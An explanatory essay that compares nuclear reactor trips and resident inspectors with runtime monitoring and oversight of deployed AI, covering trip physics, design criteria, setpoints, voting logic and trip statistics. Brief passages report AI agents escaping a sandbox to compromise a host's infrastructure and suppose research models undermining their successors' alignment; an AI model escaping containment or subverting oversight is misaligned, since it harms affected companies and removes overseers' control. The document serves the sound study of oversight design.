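# Automatic reactor trips and resident inspectors as models for overseeing deployed AI

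## What reactor trips and resident inspectors are, and why they are compared with AI oversight

A reactor trip, also known as a scram, is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. A resident inspector is a government employee who works full time at one nuclear plant and checks whether the company running it meets safety requirements. Both are safeguards for a plant that is already operating, after the regulator has approved its design.

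AI companies and governments similarly need some way to oversee AI systems that millions of people already use and that no one could fully test beforehand. Nuclear power is one of the places they look for examples. Bennett observes in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* that people who imagine strict regulation of the leading AI companies often picture officials stationed in the companies' offices. That picture comes from the resident inspectors at American reactors. The reactor trip is an equally obvious precedent for a device that cuts off a misbehaving AI system. Judging either comparison requires knowing how the nuclear practices work, starting with the physics.

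### Fission, control rods and decay heat

A nuclear plant uses the heat of splitting atoms to boil water, and the steam drives a turbine that generates electricity. Most American power reactors burn uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes an unstable uranium-236 nucleus, which splits about four times in five. Each split, or fission, releases heat and two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction.

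Some neutrons cause another fission, while others leak out of the core or are absorbed without causing one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training manual *The Fission Process and Heat Production* explains that a reactor runs at steady power when each fission leads, on average, to exactly one more. Power climbs if the average is higher, and the reaction dies away if it is lower.

Control rods change this balance. They contain a material that absorbs neutrons strongly, so pushing them into the core leaves fewer neutrons to cause fission and lowers the reactor's power, while pulling them out raises it. Operators can adjust power by moving the rods a little at a time. In a trip, the same rods go all the way in at once.

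That stops the chain reaction but not all of the heat. The radioactive fragments left over from fission keep warming the fuel as they decay. Control rods have no effect on this decay heat, because it does not depend on neutrons. The US Department of Energy handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* puts decay heat at 5 to 6 per cent of the reactor's full thermal power just after shutdown, and at less than 1 per cent about an hour later. The engineer Nick Touran (2011) puts it at 6 to 7 per cent at the start, falling below 1 per cent within a day. The amount of decay heat depends partly on how hard and how long the reactor had been running.

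The disagreement matters less than the absolute amount of heat. In a large plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 6 per cent is 180 megawatts and 1 per cent is still 30. Cooling has to remove that heat. The metal cladding around the fuel is normally at about 650°F (roughly 340°C), and damage can begin above 1,800°F (about 980°C). If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts even though the chain reaction stopped long before, as happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011.

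A trip cuts most of the reactor's heat output within seconds, but the cooling must also keep working for the plant to reach a safe state, meaning one in which people can leave it alone without it causing harm.

### The trip, the inspector and who is responsible

The NRC's glossary entry, *Scram*, defines a trip as a sudden shutdown, usually by rapid insertion of control rods, which either the operator or an automatic system can start. The rods take two to four seconds to go in. In an automatic trip, sensors track quantities such as the reactor's power and the pressure and water level in its vessel. When enough readings pass a preset limit (the setpoint), the protection system inserts the rods without waiting for a human decision. Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, lists seven conditions that trip a boiling water reactor, a common type in which the water boils inside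 the reactor vessel. Some are signs of trouble in or around the core, such as a falling water level. Another is that the tank that receives the water pushed out by the rods is already filling up. There may soon be no room for that water, and the rods could stall, so the protection system trips the reactor while they can still go in.

A resident inspector works much more slowly than an automatic trip. According to an NRC backgrounder of December 2022, every American plant has at least two resident inspectors, and the agency employs about 150, including those at fuel factories and construction sites. On a given day an inspector might read the control room's logbook, watch a repair or check that the company has fixed a fault it reported. Inspectors do not run the plant, so they take a serious finding to the plant's operators, who must correct it, and to their own managers at the NRC, who consider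 enforcement action.

Proposals for AI often blur the division of labour behind this arrangement. Operators control the reactor hour by hour and can trip it by hand. They work for the licensee, the company that holds the licence to run the plant. *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems*, by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes the wider arrangement. The licensee has prime responsibility for safety. The regulator oversees the licensee independently and can stop its operations if it fails in that responsibility. An inspector on site does not take over the responsibility, and a licensee cannot excuse an unsafe plant by pointing out that the inspector never objected.

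*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how a 1954 US law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards, in addition to running a weapons programme. One agency could not do all of this credibly. The commission put its military and promotional work first, and the public gradually lost confidence in its safety programme. The NRC, an independent regulator, later took over regulation but not promotion.

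### Defence in depth

Neither the trip nor the inspector is meant to keep a plant safe alone. Nuclear engineers build in several layers of protection in case one fails, an approach they call defence in depth. The NRC's glossary entry *Defense in depth* states that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon." *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) traces the idea to the trench warfare of the First World War and its use in nuclear safety to the 1950s. The layers are needed because designers, who plan for every accident they can think of, may have missed some, and even an accident they foresaw may unfold in a way they did not expect.

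Extra layers help only if they do not all fail together. Drouin illustrates this with pumps. A plant with several pumps for one job has redundancy. The pumps are also independent if each has its own pipes and compartment, and diverse if some run on electric motors and others on steam. Without diversity, a single power cut could stop every pump, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) arranges the layers in five levels, each of which comes into play when the one before it fails:

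| Level | Purpose | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep abnormal operation from arising | Cautious design, good construction |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Control and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for, such as a burst coolant pipe | Emergency cooling and other safety systems |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident that goes beyond the design | Accident management by plant staff |
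| 5 | Protect the public after a large release | Sheltering, evacuation, food controls |

The IAEA report lists protection systems, including the trip, at level 2 in its summary table but also discusses them under level 3. That seems reasonable, since the same few seconds of rod movement can end a minor disturbance or be the first step in dealing with an accident.

Resident inspectors have no row in the table. The report treats the regulator's work as contributing to defence in depth from outside, partly because inspections can reveal that a plant has implemented one of the levels badly. An inspector who watches technicians test the trip sensors is checking a layer, not adding another of the same kind. The trip responds to a measurement in seconds, while the inspector uses logbooks, repairs and conversations to form a judgement over months, including about whether the trip would work if needed.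 It would therefore be odd to ask which of the two is better, and a proposal to copy only one of them for AI would lack either the fast response or the longer-term judgement.

The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), an addendum for newer and smaller reactors, found that defence in depth is still valid but that plants should do more to keep its levels independent of one another.

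### Runtime oversight of AI

Runtime oversight means watching an AI system while people are using it and being able to intervene. It differs from the testing a company does before release, much as running a reactor differs from approving its design. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues for it on the grounds that AI systems vary in their behaviour and do things their makers did not predict. The methods are still unsettled. After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance on how to monitor AI systems after deployment.

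In an ordinary case of automatic blocking, someone might ask a public chatbot how to make a nerve agent. A runtime monitor, separate software that reads the conversation, rates the request as dangerous. The service then withholds the answer before the user sees any of it, without any person taking part.

Human review is slower. Suppose another customer's requests each look harmless, but over several weeks they start to resemble preparation for fraud. The monitor flags the account, and the next day an employee reads through the conversations and decides whether to close the account.

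The block looks much like a trip. The review looks somewhat like inspection, but the reviewer works for the AI company, while a resident inspector works for the regulator. A closer counterpart to a resident inspector would be an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called for such evaluators, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

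There are reasons to want both fast and slow oversight. Bennett points out that automatic monitoring is feasible only where data are highly standardised, and that it misses the odd, unstructured information a person can uncover by asking questions. But people cannot read everything. In *Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop propose combining the two timescales. Monitors would read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while working towards an answer) as the model is used, and governments would combine the results with long-term data on AI's spread and effects in each sector.

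### Sudden and gradual failure

According to Bennett, how closely a regulator needs to watch depends on how fast safety can deteriorate. Reactors can go wrong at very different speeds.

The valves that admit steam to the turbine can close in a split second, as Lochbaum describes. The steam then has nowhere to go, and pressure in the reactor rises. An inspector couldn't do anything useful in that time, and an operator might not either, so the closing of the valves trips the reactor automatically. Corrosion, by contrast, can thin a pipe wall for years while every reading in the control room stays normal, so the protection system has nothing to act on. Finding the problem requires examining the pipe or noticing that the company has stopped examining it.

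A slow failure can lead to a fast one. According to the IAEA report, untreated corrosion can end in a sudden rupture, and the plant then needs its automatic systems. Part of the purpose of slow oversight is therefore to reduce the need for fast oversight.

AI systems also fail at both speeds. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI (2026) lists the breach among several serious containment failures that AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed within a few weeks. Containment of this sort fails at a particular moment, and a safeguard has to act around that moment to be of much use.

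A gradual failure could occur at a hospital that uses a model to sort referrals by urgency. The model is accurate when the hospital buys it, but the mix of patients changes and the model misjudges a few more of them each month. Every output looks normal, so a monitor that reads outputs one at a time has nothing to block. To detect this failure, someone has to compare the model's decisions with what later happened to the patients. Bennett raises the possibility of a more serious gradual failure, in which the models a company uses for its own AI research undermine the alignment of their successors, meaning how far the later models pursue what their makers intend. This could happen well before any release to the public.

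AI may need a trip for its sudden failures and resident inspectors for its gradual ones, but having the same kinds of failure as nuclear plants does not mean that the same remedies will work. A trip relies on quantities that instruments can measure. It also relies on the heat left after shutdown being roughly predictable and on other equipment being able to remove it. Inspectors rely on settled requirements to inspect against and a regulator that can stop the plant. Bennett, who favours close supervision of AI companies, concedes that nuclear power has widely agreed measures of risk and that there is no consensus yet on how to measure the safety of an AI model. Whether either practice would work for AI depends on which features make it work in nuclear power, and on whether AI systems and the companies that run them have those features or could acquire them.

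## Design rules and calculations: how an automatic trip is justified

A protection system can fail to trip the reactor in an emergency, or it can trip the reactor when nothing is wrong. Designers can usually make one error rarer by accepting more of the other, for instance by moving a setpoint. To get a licence, they have to show that a failure to trip is very unlikely. They also need spurious trips to be rare, because the plant can't sell electricity while the reactor is shut down. They justify the design partly by following published rules and partly by calculation.

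### From sensor to rods

If the pumps that feed a boiling water reactor falter, the water level in its vessel begins to drop. Four sensors measure the level. In the arrangement Lochbaum describes, two feed one half of the trip logic and two feed the other half. When the first sensor registers a low level, its half of the logic trips, but the control rods don't move until a sensor feeding the other half also registers a low level. The protection system then cuts the power to valves that hold back high-pressure water, and the water drives the rods up into the core. Sensing and switching typically take about a second and the rods another two to four, so the whole sequence ends roughly five seconds after the level crosses the setpoint.

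Pressurised water reactors, the more common American type, keep their water under enough pressure that it does not boil in the vessel. Electromagnets hold the rods above the core. A trip opens circuit breakers, the magnets lose their current and the rods fall. High neutron flux is one of the fastest trip signals. Detectors beside the vessel count neutrons leaking from the core, which gives an almost immediate measure of the fission rate. The rods typically start to fall about half a second after the flux reaches the trip level.

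Both designs need electricity to keep the rods out of the core and none to put them in.

### What American rules demand

The General Design Criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations set minimum requirements for water-cooled nuclear plants. Criterion 10 requires the fuel to stay within specified limits during normal operation, which includes disturbances that engineers expect at least once in a plant's life, such as losing all power from the grid. Criterion 20 requires the protection system to act automatically to keep the fuel within those limits, and also to detect accidents and start the other safety equipment. Criterion 25 covers malfunctions of the rod controls themselves, such as accidentally pulling out a rod.

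Criterion 29 requires "an extremely high probability" that the protection system and the rods will work in such disturbances, but it gives no figure. The other criteria are more concrete because they specify how to build the system.

Criterion 21 rules out any design in which a single failure disables the protection. The regulation counts several failures with one origin as a single failure, so four sensors on one power cable would not pass. The criterion also requires that technicians be able to test each channel while the reactor is running. In Lochbaum's example, workers make one level sensor register a slowly falling level until it trips its half of the logic, which leaves the reactor one signal away from a shutdown. They check that the trip happened at the right value, return the sensor to normal and move on to the next.

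Criterion 22 covers events that could disable several channels at once, such as an earthquake, maintenance, or the heat and steam of the accident itself. Designers must show that the protection would still work. They must also use diversity "to the extent practical", for example by measuring two different quantities that would each reveal the same accident.

Criterion 23 requires fail-safe design. If the protection system loses power, is disconnected or gets too hot or wet, it must fail into a safe state or one that the designer has shown to be acceptable. The magnets and valves described above meet this requirement because a power cut trips the reactor. Many sensors also signal danger when they break. But fail-safe design does not cover every fault. Lochbaum gives the example of a wrongly calibrated level sensor that would not signal danger until the water had dropped below the fuel. The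 sensor's power and wiring are intact, so only testing it or comparing it with the other sensors would expose the fault.

Criterion 24 separates protection from the ordinary control system, which adjusts water flow and power from minute to minute. Otherwise, one fault could both start an emergency and hide it. For example, if a level sensor feeds both systems and sticks at a high reading, the control system cuts the water supply because the vessel seems too full. The real level then falls, but the sensor still reads high. The criterion therefore requires the rest of the protection system to meet all the reliability requirements by itself when such a shared component fails.

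This is one reason to have four channels. If two channels must agree to trip the reactor and there are only three, the stuck sensor and one unrelated failure would leave one working channel, which is not enough. A fourth channel would leave two working, so the reactor would still trip.

The criteria are short, and much of the engineering detail is in standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) explains which edition applies to each plant. Applications filed since May 1999 must meet the 1991 edition of IEEE 603. Plants with construction permits issued between 1971 and May 1999 may follow either that edition or its predecessor, IEEE 279, and older plants may keep to the terms of their original licences. Under IEEE 279, the protection system ends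 where its signal reaches the equipment that will act on it. The rods and their drives are outside that boundary, so the rods can fail to move even when the protection system works correctly.

### Deriving a setpoint

Engineers set a setpoint by working backwards from the damage they want to prevent. They start with a safety limit on the fuel, such as the point at which a film of steam would form on the cladding and stop the water from cooling it properly.

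Analysts then simulate the disturbances the plant has to withstand. In each simulation, they assume the trip signal comes only when the reactor's true power reaches a fixed level, called the analytical limit. They then include the delay in the electronics, during which power keeps rising, followed by the full time the rods take to go in. If power is climbing by 10 percentage points a second, a half-second delay adds 5 points before any rod moves. The analytical limit is acceptable if the fuel stays within its safety limit in every simulation.

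Instruments are never exactly right, so the setpoint has to be lower than the analytical limit. In a document published by the NRC, the operating limits for one four-channel plant require a trip at 109.0 per cent of *indicated* full power. The document then adds an allowance for error. If the instruments read 3 points low, an indicated 109 per cent is really 112. Westinghouse reactors also commonly have a high-flux setpoint of 109 per cent, with an analytical limit of 118, which leaves 9 points for error.

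Tuley and Miller (1984), in *Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems*, describe how the company decided whether such a gap was large enough at Comanche Peak, a plant in Texas. They express errors as a percentage of an instrument's span, the full range it can measure. The neutron flux instruments span 0 to 120 per cent of full power, so 9 points of power come to 7.5 per cent of span. Several errors have to fit into that space:

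- the flux at the detector may not match the power in the core
- technicians calibrate the sensor and the electronics with limited accuracy
- both drift between calibrations
- temperature affects both
- the device that compares the reading with the setpoint has a tolerance of its own

The usual way to combine independent errors is to square them, add the squares and take the square root. Adding up the worst case for every error would give a very large and unduly pessimistic allowance, because independent errors are seldom all in the same direction. For three invented errors of 1, 1 and 0.5 per cent of span, simple addition gives 2.5 per cent, while the square-root method gives 1.5 per cent.

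The method is valid only if the errors are independent. Suppose the two 1 per cent errors tend to occur together because one calibration job affects both. They must then be added first and treated as a single error of 2 per cent, which raises the total to about 2.1 per cent. Tuley and Miller treat linked errors this way. They calculate an error of 1.66 per cent of span for the sensors that detect a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps a pressurised water reactor's coolant under pressure. Treating all the sensor errors as independent would have wrongly given 1.32 per cent.

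The result is an allowance that should cover a channel's actual error with 95 per cent probability. The rest of the gap is margin, and Tuley and Miller report significant margin for nearly every trip. Westinghouse kept the individual errors for neutron flux confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat that calculation. The drift figures came from a survey of the fault reports that plants had sent to the NRC, so the calculation depended on operating experience as well as laboratory accuracy.

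Instruments keep drifting once the plant is running, so its licence conditions also include an "allowable value" between the setpoint and the analytical limit. Technicians set the channel to trip at the setpoint. If a later test finds that the trip point has drifted but is still within the allowable value, they readjust it. If it has drifted past the allowable value, the plant has violated its licence conditions, even if the trip point has not reached the analytical limit.

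A designer could gain more margin by setting the trip at, say, 102 per cent. Ordinary fluctuations would then trip the reactor repeatedly, and after every trip the plant has to remove its decay heat under changed conditions. The 109 per cent setting is a compromise, but it starts from a physical limit and a tested model of how the reactor approaches that limit. To derive an AI monitor's threshold in the same way, a company would need a level of harm to stay below and a model connecting the monitor's score to that harm.

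### The two-out-of-four vote

A well-chosen setpoint is of little use if the channel is broken. Many plants therefore measure each important quantity with four channels and trip the reactor when any two pass the setpoint. The benefit is easy to calculate if the channels fail independently.

Suppose each channel misses a real emergency 1 per cent of the time. The vote fails only if at least three of the four miss. There are four ways to choose three channels, so the chance that exactly three miss is 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99. Adding the chance that all four miss, 0.01⁴, gives about 4 in a million.

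Now suppose that each channel also has a 1 per cent chance of giving a false signal at a given moment. A spurious trip needs at least two false signals together. There are six possible pairs, and the chance comes to about 6 in 10,000. The same arithmetic for other rules shows why two out of four is popular:

| Channels that must agree | Chance of missing an emergency | Chance of a spurious trip |
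|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Any 1 of 4 | 1 in 100 million | 4 in 100 |
| Any 2 of 4 | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |
| Any 3 of 4 | 6 in 10,000 | 4 in a million |
| All 4 | 4 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |

Requiring two signals instead of one makes spurious trips more than 60 times rarer but gives up some protection against missed emergencies. Requiring three would make spurious trips rarer still but miss about 150 times as many emergencies. That is a poor trade because a missed trip can melt fuel, while a spurious one loses a day or so of electricity.

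The boiling water arrangement described earlier can also trip on two of four sensors, but the two must be on different halves of the logic. If both sensors on one half miss an emergency, the other two cannot trip the reactor. With the same 1 per cent figures, this design misses about 2 emergencies in 10,000 and trips falsely about 4 times in 10,000. It is about 50 times more likely to miss an emergency than a true two-out-of-four vote, but about 50 times less likely to than a single sensor. Lochbaum points out that different measurements share the same two halves, so a pressure sensor on one half and an unrelated containment sensor on the other can trip the reactor together. That makes missed emergencies less likely and false trips more likely.

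Voting also explains the rules on bypasses. Technicians sometimes have to take a channel out of service to repair or test it, and Criterion 21 generally requires that enough redundancy remain while they do. They can leave the channel out of the vote, which then needs two of the remaining three. This raises the chance of a miss from 4 in a million to about 3 in 10,000. Or they can put the channel into its tripped position, where it counts as a permanent vote for shutdown, so one more signal is enough to shut down the reactor. This lowers the chance of a miss to 1 in a million but raises the chance of a spurious trip to about 3 in 100. Licence conditions generally limit how long a plant can run with a faulty channel left out of the vote, but let it keep running once the channel is in its tripped position.

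Some bypasses are part of normal operation. Many pressurised water reactors have a second, lower high-flux setpoint, at about 25 per cent of full power, that protects the reactor during startup. Operators must bypass it to raise power further. Under IEEE 603, the control room must display which channels are out of service, and the system restores the low setpoint automatically when power drops back into the range where it matters, so operators do not have to remember to remove the bypass.

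### Shared causes

The figure of 4 in a million depends on the channels failing independently, and even a small departure from that assumption makes it far too low. Suppose 5 per cent of each channel's misses come from a cause that disables all four channels at once. The chance that all four fail this way is 5 per cent of 1 per cent, or 5 in 10,000. Unrelated failures add only between 3 and 4 in a million. The system is now more than 100 times as likely to miss an emergency, and over 99 per cent of its misses have a shared cause.

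Adding channels would not help. With six instead of four, and two still enough to trip, unrelated misses would almost disappear, but the total would remain 5 in 10,000. Halving the share of common causes would nearly halve it. The 1 and 5 per cent here are round numbers for illustration, and the measured reliability of real protection systems has to come from operating records. But with any realistic figures, once there are a few redundant channels, effort is better spent on finding what they have in common than on adding more.

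The shared cause of failure may be a batch of faulty parts, or one technician who makes the same mistake four times. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, according to Lochbaum, an incorrect maintenance practice "glued" trip relays in place so they could not move when needed. In 1984, the NRC adopted a rule requiring additional equipment for cases where the trip itself fails.

Software makes the problem harder because four channels running the same program contain the same bugs, and an unusual combination of readings could defeat them all at once. Voting would not help, since the channels would all give the same wrong answer. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the American nuclear industry, warned that replacing analogue instruments with digital ones can introduce systematic failures of this kind even where it makes individual components more reliable (NEI, 2021).

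Regulators have been slow to specify what designers must do about this. As of August 2026, the introduction to the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* in the Code of Federal Regulations still listed systematic, simultaneous failures of redundant protection equipment among the matters for which requirements are incomplete. The 1991 edition of IEEE 603 has no clause on common-cause failure, but the 2018 edition does, and the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition in December 2025. New applicants would have to meet it, while existing plants could choose to do so when they modify their systems.

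Only one sentence of the clause would be binding, the one that requires designers to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function. The NRC treats the rest as guidance because its own policy now accepts a wider range of solutions. A designer may use different equipment as a backup or argue from an estimate of risk that another measure is good enough. This flexible approach makes sense for a fault with mild consequences, but it relies more on estimates of how often software fails in ways nobody has yet seen, and those estimates are hard to check.

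In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, applies the same caution to AI in nuclear plants. Bye observes that emergency shutdown systems have traditionally depended on diversity, analogue backups and formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system does what its specification requires). The industry was sceptical of even ordinary digital equipment in these systems, and Bye does not think that this part of the plant is ready for AI. An AI system that answers correctly 94 per cent of the time may be useful elsewhere, but nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. Bye is more open to AI in ordinary control if its inputs and outputs are restricted and a conventional system can handle the consequences if it fails, in which case the argument for safety rests on the conventional system.

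### Whether the 2026 proposals change the rules

The American rules are under unusually broad revision. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to reform its regulations, and in September 2026 the agency proposed overhauling its rules for reactor licensing and oversight. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) gives the agency's list of ten main changes. They include a more flexible approach to earthquake design and to licensing control-room staff, but none of them alters the criteria for protection systems.

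The proposal would update the requirements for reporting non-emergency events, which could affect what outsiders learn about trips. These events currently include any unplanned trip of a reactor that is sustaining a chain reaction. After such a trip, the licensee must notify the NRC within four hours and send a written report within 60 days. Researchers depend on these reports to find out how often protection systems act and why.

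An earlier package, from July 2026, contained 17 measures by Power Magazine's count, including more use of risk-informed alternatives to long-standing prescriptive requirements. A more drastic petition from outside the agency would delete the paragraph that makes the IEEE standards compulsory, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Considers Updating the Technical Rulebook for Nuclear Plant Safety* (2025). Six months later, the NRC went in the opposite direction and proposed adopting a newer edition.

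### Machine first, operator later

Criterion 20 requires automatic action but does not specify how soon a designer may rely on people instead. Designers usually leave whatever has to happen in the first minutes to equipment, and assume operator action in the safety analysis only after that. Operators need time to notice a problem, work out what it is from many alarms, find the right procedure and carry it out.

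British guidance generally puts the line between automatic and human action at 30 minutes, as do other western European regulators. Designers must justify relying on any earlier human action. The United States has no single figure. Analyses of pipe breaks in many older boiling water reactors assume that operators do nothing for the first 10 minutes, and an industry standard bases the time on the type of event and the number of steps the operators must take. The IAEA's requirements call for a "justified" period without giving a number.

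These periods limit what a designer may assume, because the plant must be safe even if nobody trips the reactor by hand. Operators do not have to wait, and can trip it at any moment if they see trouble coming.

A newer set of American rules, Part 53, leaves the division more open. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design and Analysis Requirements*, design features of commercial nuclear plants must meet the safety criteria in combination with "corresponding human actions and programmatic controls". An applicant could therefore propose a different division, for example if a small reactor heats up so slowly that its operators have hours to respond.

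As automation increases, Bye expects operators to spend more of their time monitoring and reviewing, and asks whether people who have only ever watched a plant will be able to step in after a long quiet period. The 30-minute rule gives operators time to respond, but it does not keep them in practice.

### Steps short of a trip

A trip is a blunt response to a small deviation. Plants therefore have milder automatic steps that come first and often make it unnecessary.

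A rod block prevents operators and the automatic controls from withdrawing control rods any further, but still lets them insert rods. On many Westinghouse reactors it takes effect at about 103 per cent of full power, 6 percentage points below the trip. It stops a power rise caused by withdrawing rods, but not one with another cause, such as unusually cold water entering the core.

A power runback goes further and reduces output. When a plant loses one of its two main feedwater pumps, for instance, the other cannot supply enough water for full power. The controls can quickly reduce the turbine load and lower reactor power to what one pump can support. The plant then keeps running while workers repair the other pump. Without the runback, the falling water level would soon trip the reactor.

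Runbacks are usually part of the control system and do not have to meet all the requirements for protection equipment. They may have fewer channels and may share sensors with the controls whose failure caused the problem. Safety analyses therefore generally take no credit for them and assume that conditions keep getting worse until the trip acts.

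## Operating records: how often trips happen and how often they fail

In 1983, the average American reactor had six or seven unplanned trips. The average is now about one every two years. Failures to trip are so rare that engineers have to estimate their frequency from the failures of individual parts.

### The fall in trips

Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, collects, codes and checks licensees' trip reports for the NRC (St. Germain, *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data*). Analysts classify each trip by the event that started it and note whether certain other risky events happened along the way (Idaho National Laboratory, *Initiating Events*).

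*1983 Reactor Trip Statistics* (Eisenhut, 1984) counted 499 unplanned trips at 77 plants, an average of 6.5 each, and 87 per cent of them were automatic. One plant tripped 21 times. Plants in commercial operation for less than two years had the highest average, at 14.5 trips. *Trends and Patterns Report of Unplanned Reactor Trips* (Heltemes, 1985) counted 494 trips in 1984, at a rate 9 per cent lower than in 1983. In its rough comparison with other countries, France, Japan, West Germany and Sweden all appeared to have lower rates than the United States.

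The American rate then fell steeply. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability Study*, found a drop of about 90 per cent at Westinghouse reactors between 1984 and 1995. Later NRC figures cover only automatic trips of critical reactors, meaning those sustaining a chain reaction. These trips fell unevenly, from an average of 0.80 per plant in fiscal year 1996 to 0.75 in 2003 and 0.47 in 2005, according to the NRC's *FY2005 Long-Term Industry Trend Results*. By 2008 the average was 0.29, according to *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results*.

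*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that the yearly number of trips since 2020 has averaged about half that of 2000 to 2004, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. The decline is essentially the same per reactor, although thirteen reactors closed after 2000 and four started or restarted. NRC staff like this measure partly because it leaves little room for interpretation. They used it to support a cut in inspection hours, which the Commission approved in March 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

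An unofficial tally, NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, lists 779 trips since 2011, or about 50 a year. Operators started 315 of them (40 per cent) by hand, compared with 13 per cent in 1983. Both manual and automatic trips have become rarer, but automatic trips have fallen further.

### Trips per 7,000 critical hours

A reactor that runs for only half the year has fewer chances to trip, so the NRC adjusts for operating time. Every quarter, licensees report their unplanned trips and the number of hours for which each reactor was critical. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) gives the formula:

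indicator = unplanned trips in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ critical hours in the same quarters

A reactor's score is its number of trips per 7,000 critical hours, which is about 80 per cent of a year. A reactor with two trips in 8,000 critical hours scores 2 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000, or 1.75, and one with four trips scores 3.5. A score above 3 falls in the "increased regulatory response" band, above 6 in "required regulatory response", and above 25 in "unacceptable performance". The average plant of 1983, which was critical for 65 per cent of the year, would have scored roughly 8.

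The NRC does not display a score for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours, because a small denominator can make the rate misleadingly high. With that minimum, a single trip cannot push the rate past the first threshold, since the rate would be at most 7,000 ÷ 2,400, or about 2.9.

Trips caused by false signals or human error count towards the plant's score, as do manual trips. Runbacks and trips planned as part of a test do not. The NRC noted in 2000 that some industry representatives were unhappy about counting manual trips. One danger is that an operator who knows a manual trip will worsen the score might wait longer before starting one. The industry proposed counting "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead, and the NRC says a six-month pilot of this measure began in October 2000. The 2013 guideline still counts both manual and automatic trips.

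### The cost of an unnecessary trip

About a fifth of the 1983 trips were false alarms caused by spurious electrical signals, judging by Eisenhut's figures. Equipment faults alone caused 40 per cent of all trips, and 18 per cent of those came from spurious signals. Staff activities such as testing and maintenance were involved in another 47 per cent, and 27 per cent of those came from spurious signals. In about two-thirds of all trips, the protection system was responding to a real disturbance, though often one that began with an ordinary fault elsewhere in the plant. Operators started the remaining trips by hand.

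A 1,000-megawatt plant loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of electricity for each full day it is shut down. Over the last five years, reactors have taken an average of about 11 days to return to full power after a trip, by NukeWorker's count. That average includes trips that followed serious equipment failures, so recovering from a false alarm with nothing to repair should usually take much less time.

Trips also wear out equipment. An NRC study of ageing in protection systems treated trips, along with testing and repeated switching, as a source of wear.

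A trip also disturbs the plant, which must then remove its decay heat. Heltemes found that further equipment failures and staff errors, unrelated to the original cause, complicated recovery from some trips in 1984. Some of these could have had significant safety implications. The NRC therefore has a separate indicator for trips with complications, and a plant crosses its threshold if it has more than one such trip in four quarters. Simple calculations of voting logic tend to leave out this risk because they treat a spurious trip as harmless.

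### Fewer trips without weaker protection

In 1985, an industry council committed every American nuclear utility to reducing unplanned trips. Owners of boiling water reactors set up a committee to do this, as *Reducing boiling water reactor scram frequency* describes. Its members looked for the root causes of trips, compared data and exchanged information about maintenance. Another review from the period, *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants*, compiled more than 100 changes to design, operation, training, testing and maintenance. The design changes were mainly meant to make the feedwater, turbine-generator and electrical systems more reliable.

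Most of this work did not change the protection system. A reactor needs to trip less often if its feedwater pumps keep working, whatever its setpoints. Heltemes had similarly concluded that fewer hardware failures outside the reactor systems would significantly reduce trips. Training mattered too, and not only for operators, because workers without an operator's licence had caused about half of the human-error trips above 15 per cent power.

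One change did affect protection. Before 1986, technicians at Westinghouse plants tested each channel every month and put it in its tripped position during the test. In 1986, Westinghouse got approval to test every three months and, where the equipment allowed, to bypass the channel instead. Bypassing made spurious trips less likely but somewhat reduced protection, and less frequent testing meant a broken channel could go unnoticed for longer.

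Eide and colleagues concluded that the effect on protection was probably small, because channels contributed only 10 to 20 per cent of the estimated chance of a failure to trip. In their records, independent failures of protection-system components also fell from 81 in 1985 to 38 in 1995, and common-cause failures fell from 23 in 1986 to 5 in 1994, which suggests that equipment improved overall. The industry made trips much rarer without an apparent loss of protection, though it accepted slightly weaker testing in return.

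### Estimating a failure that has not happened

Between 1984 and 1995, Westinghouse reactors had 1,845 unplanned trips, and the protection system worked every time. Because this record doesn't show that failure is impossible, Eide and colleagues estimated the failure rate with a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a deliberately vague assumption about the rate and updates it with the evidence. The result is the same as adding half a failure and one extra trip to the record, which gives 0.5 ÷ 1,846, or about 1 in 3,700. The 90 per cent range is very wide, from about 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000.

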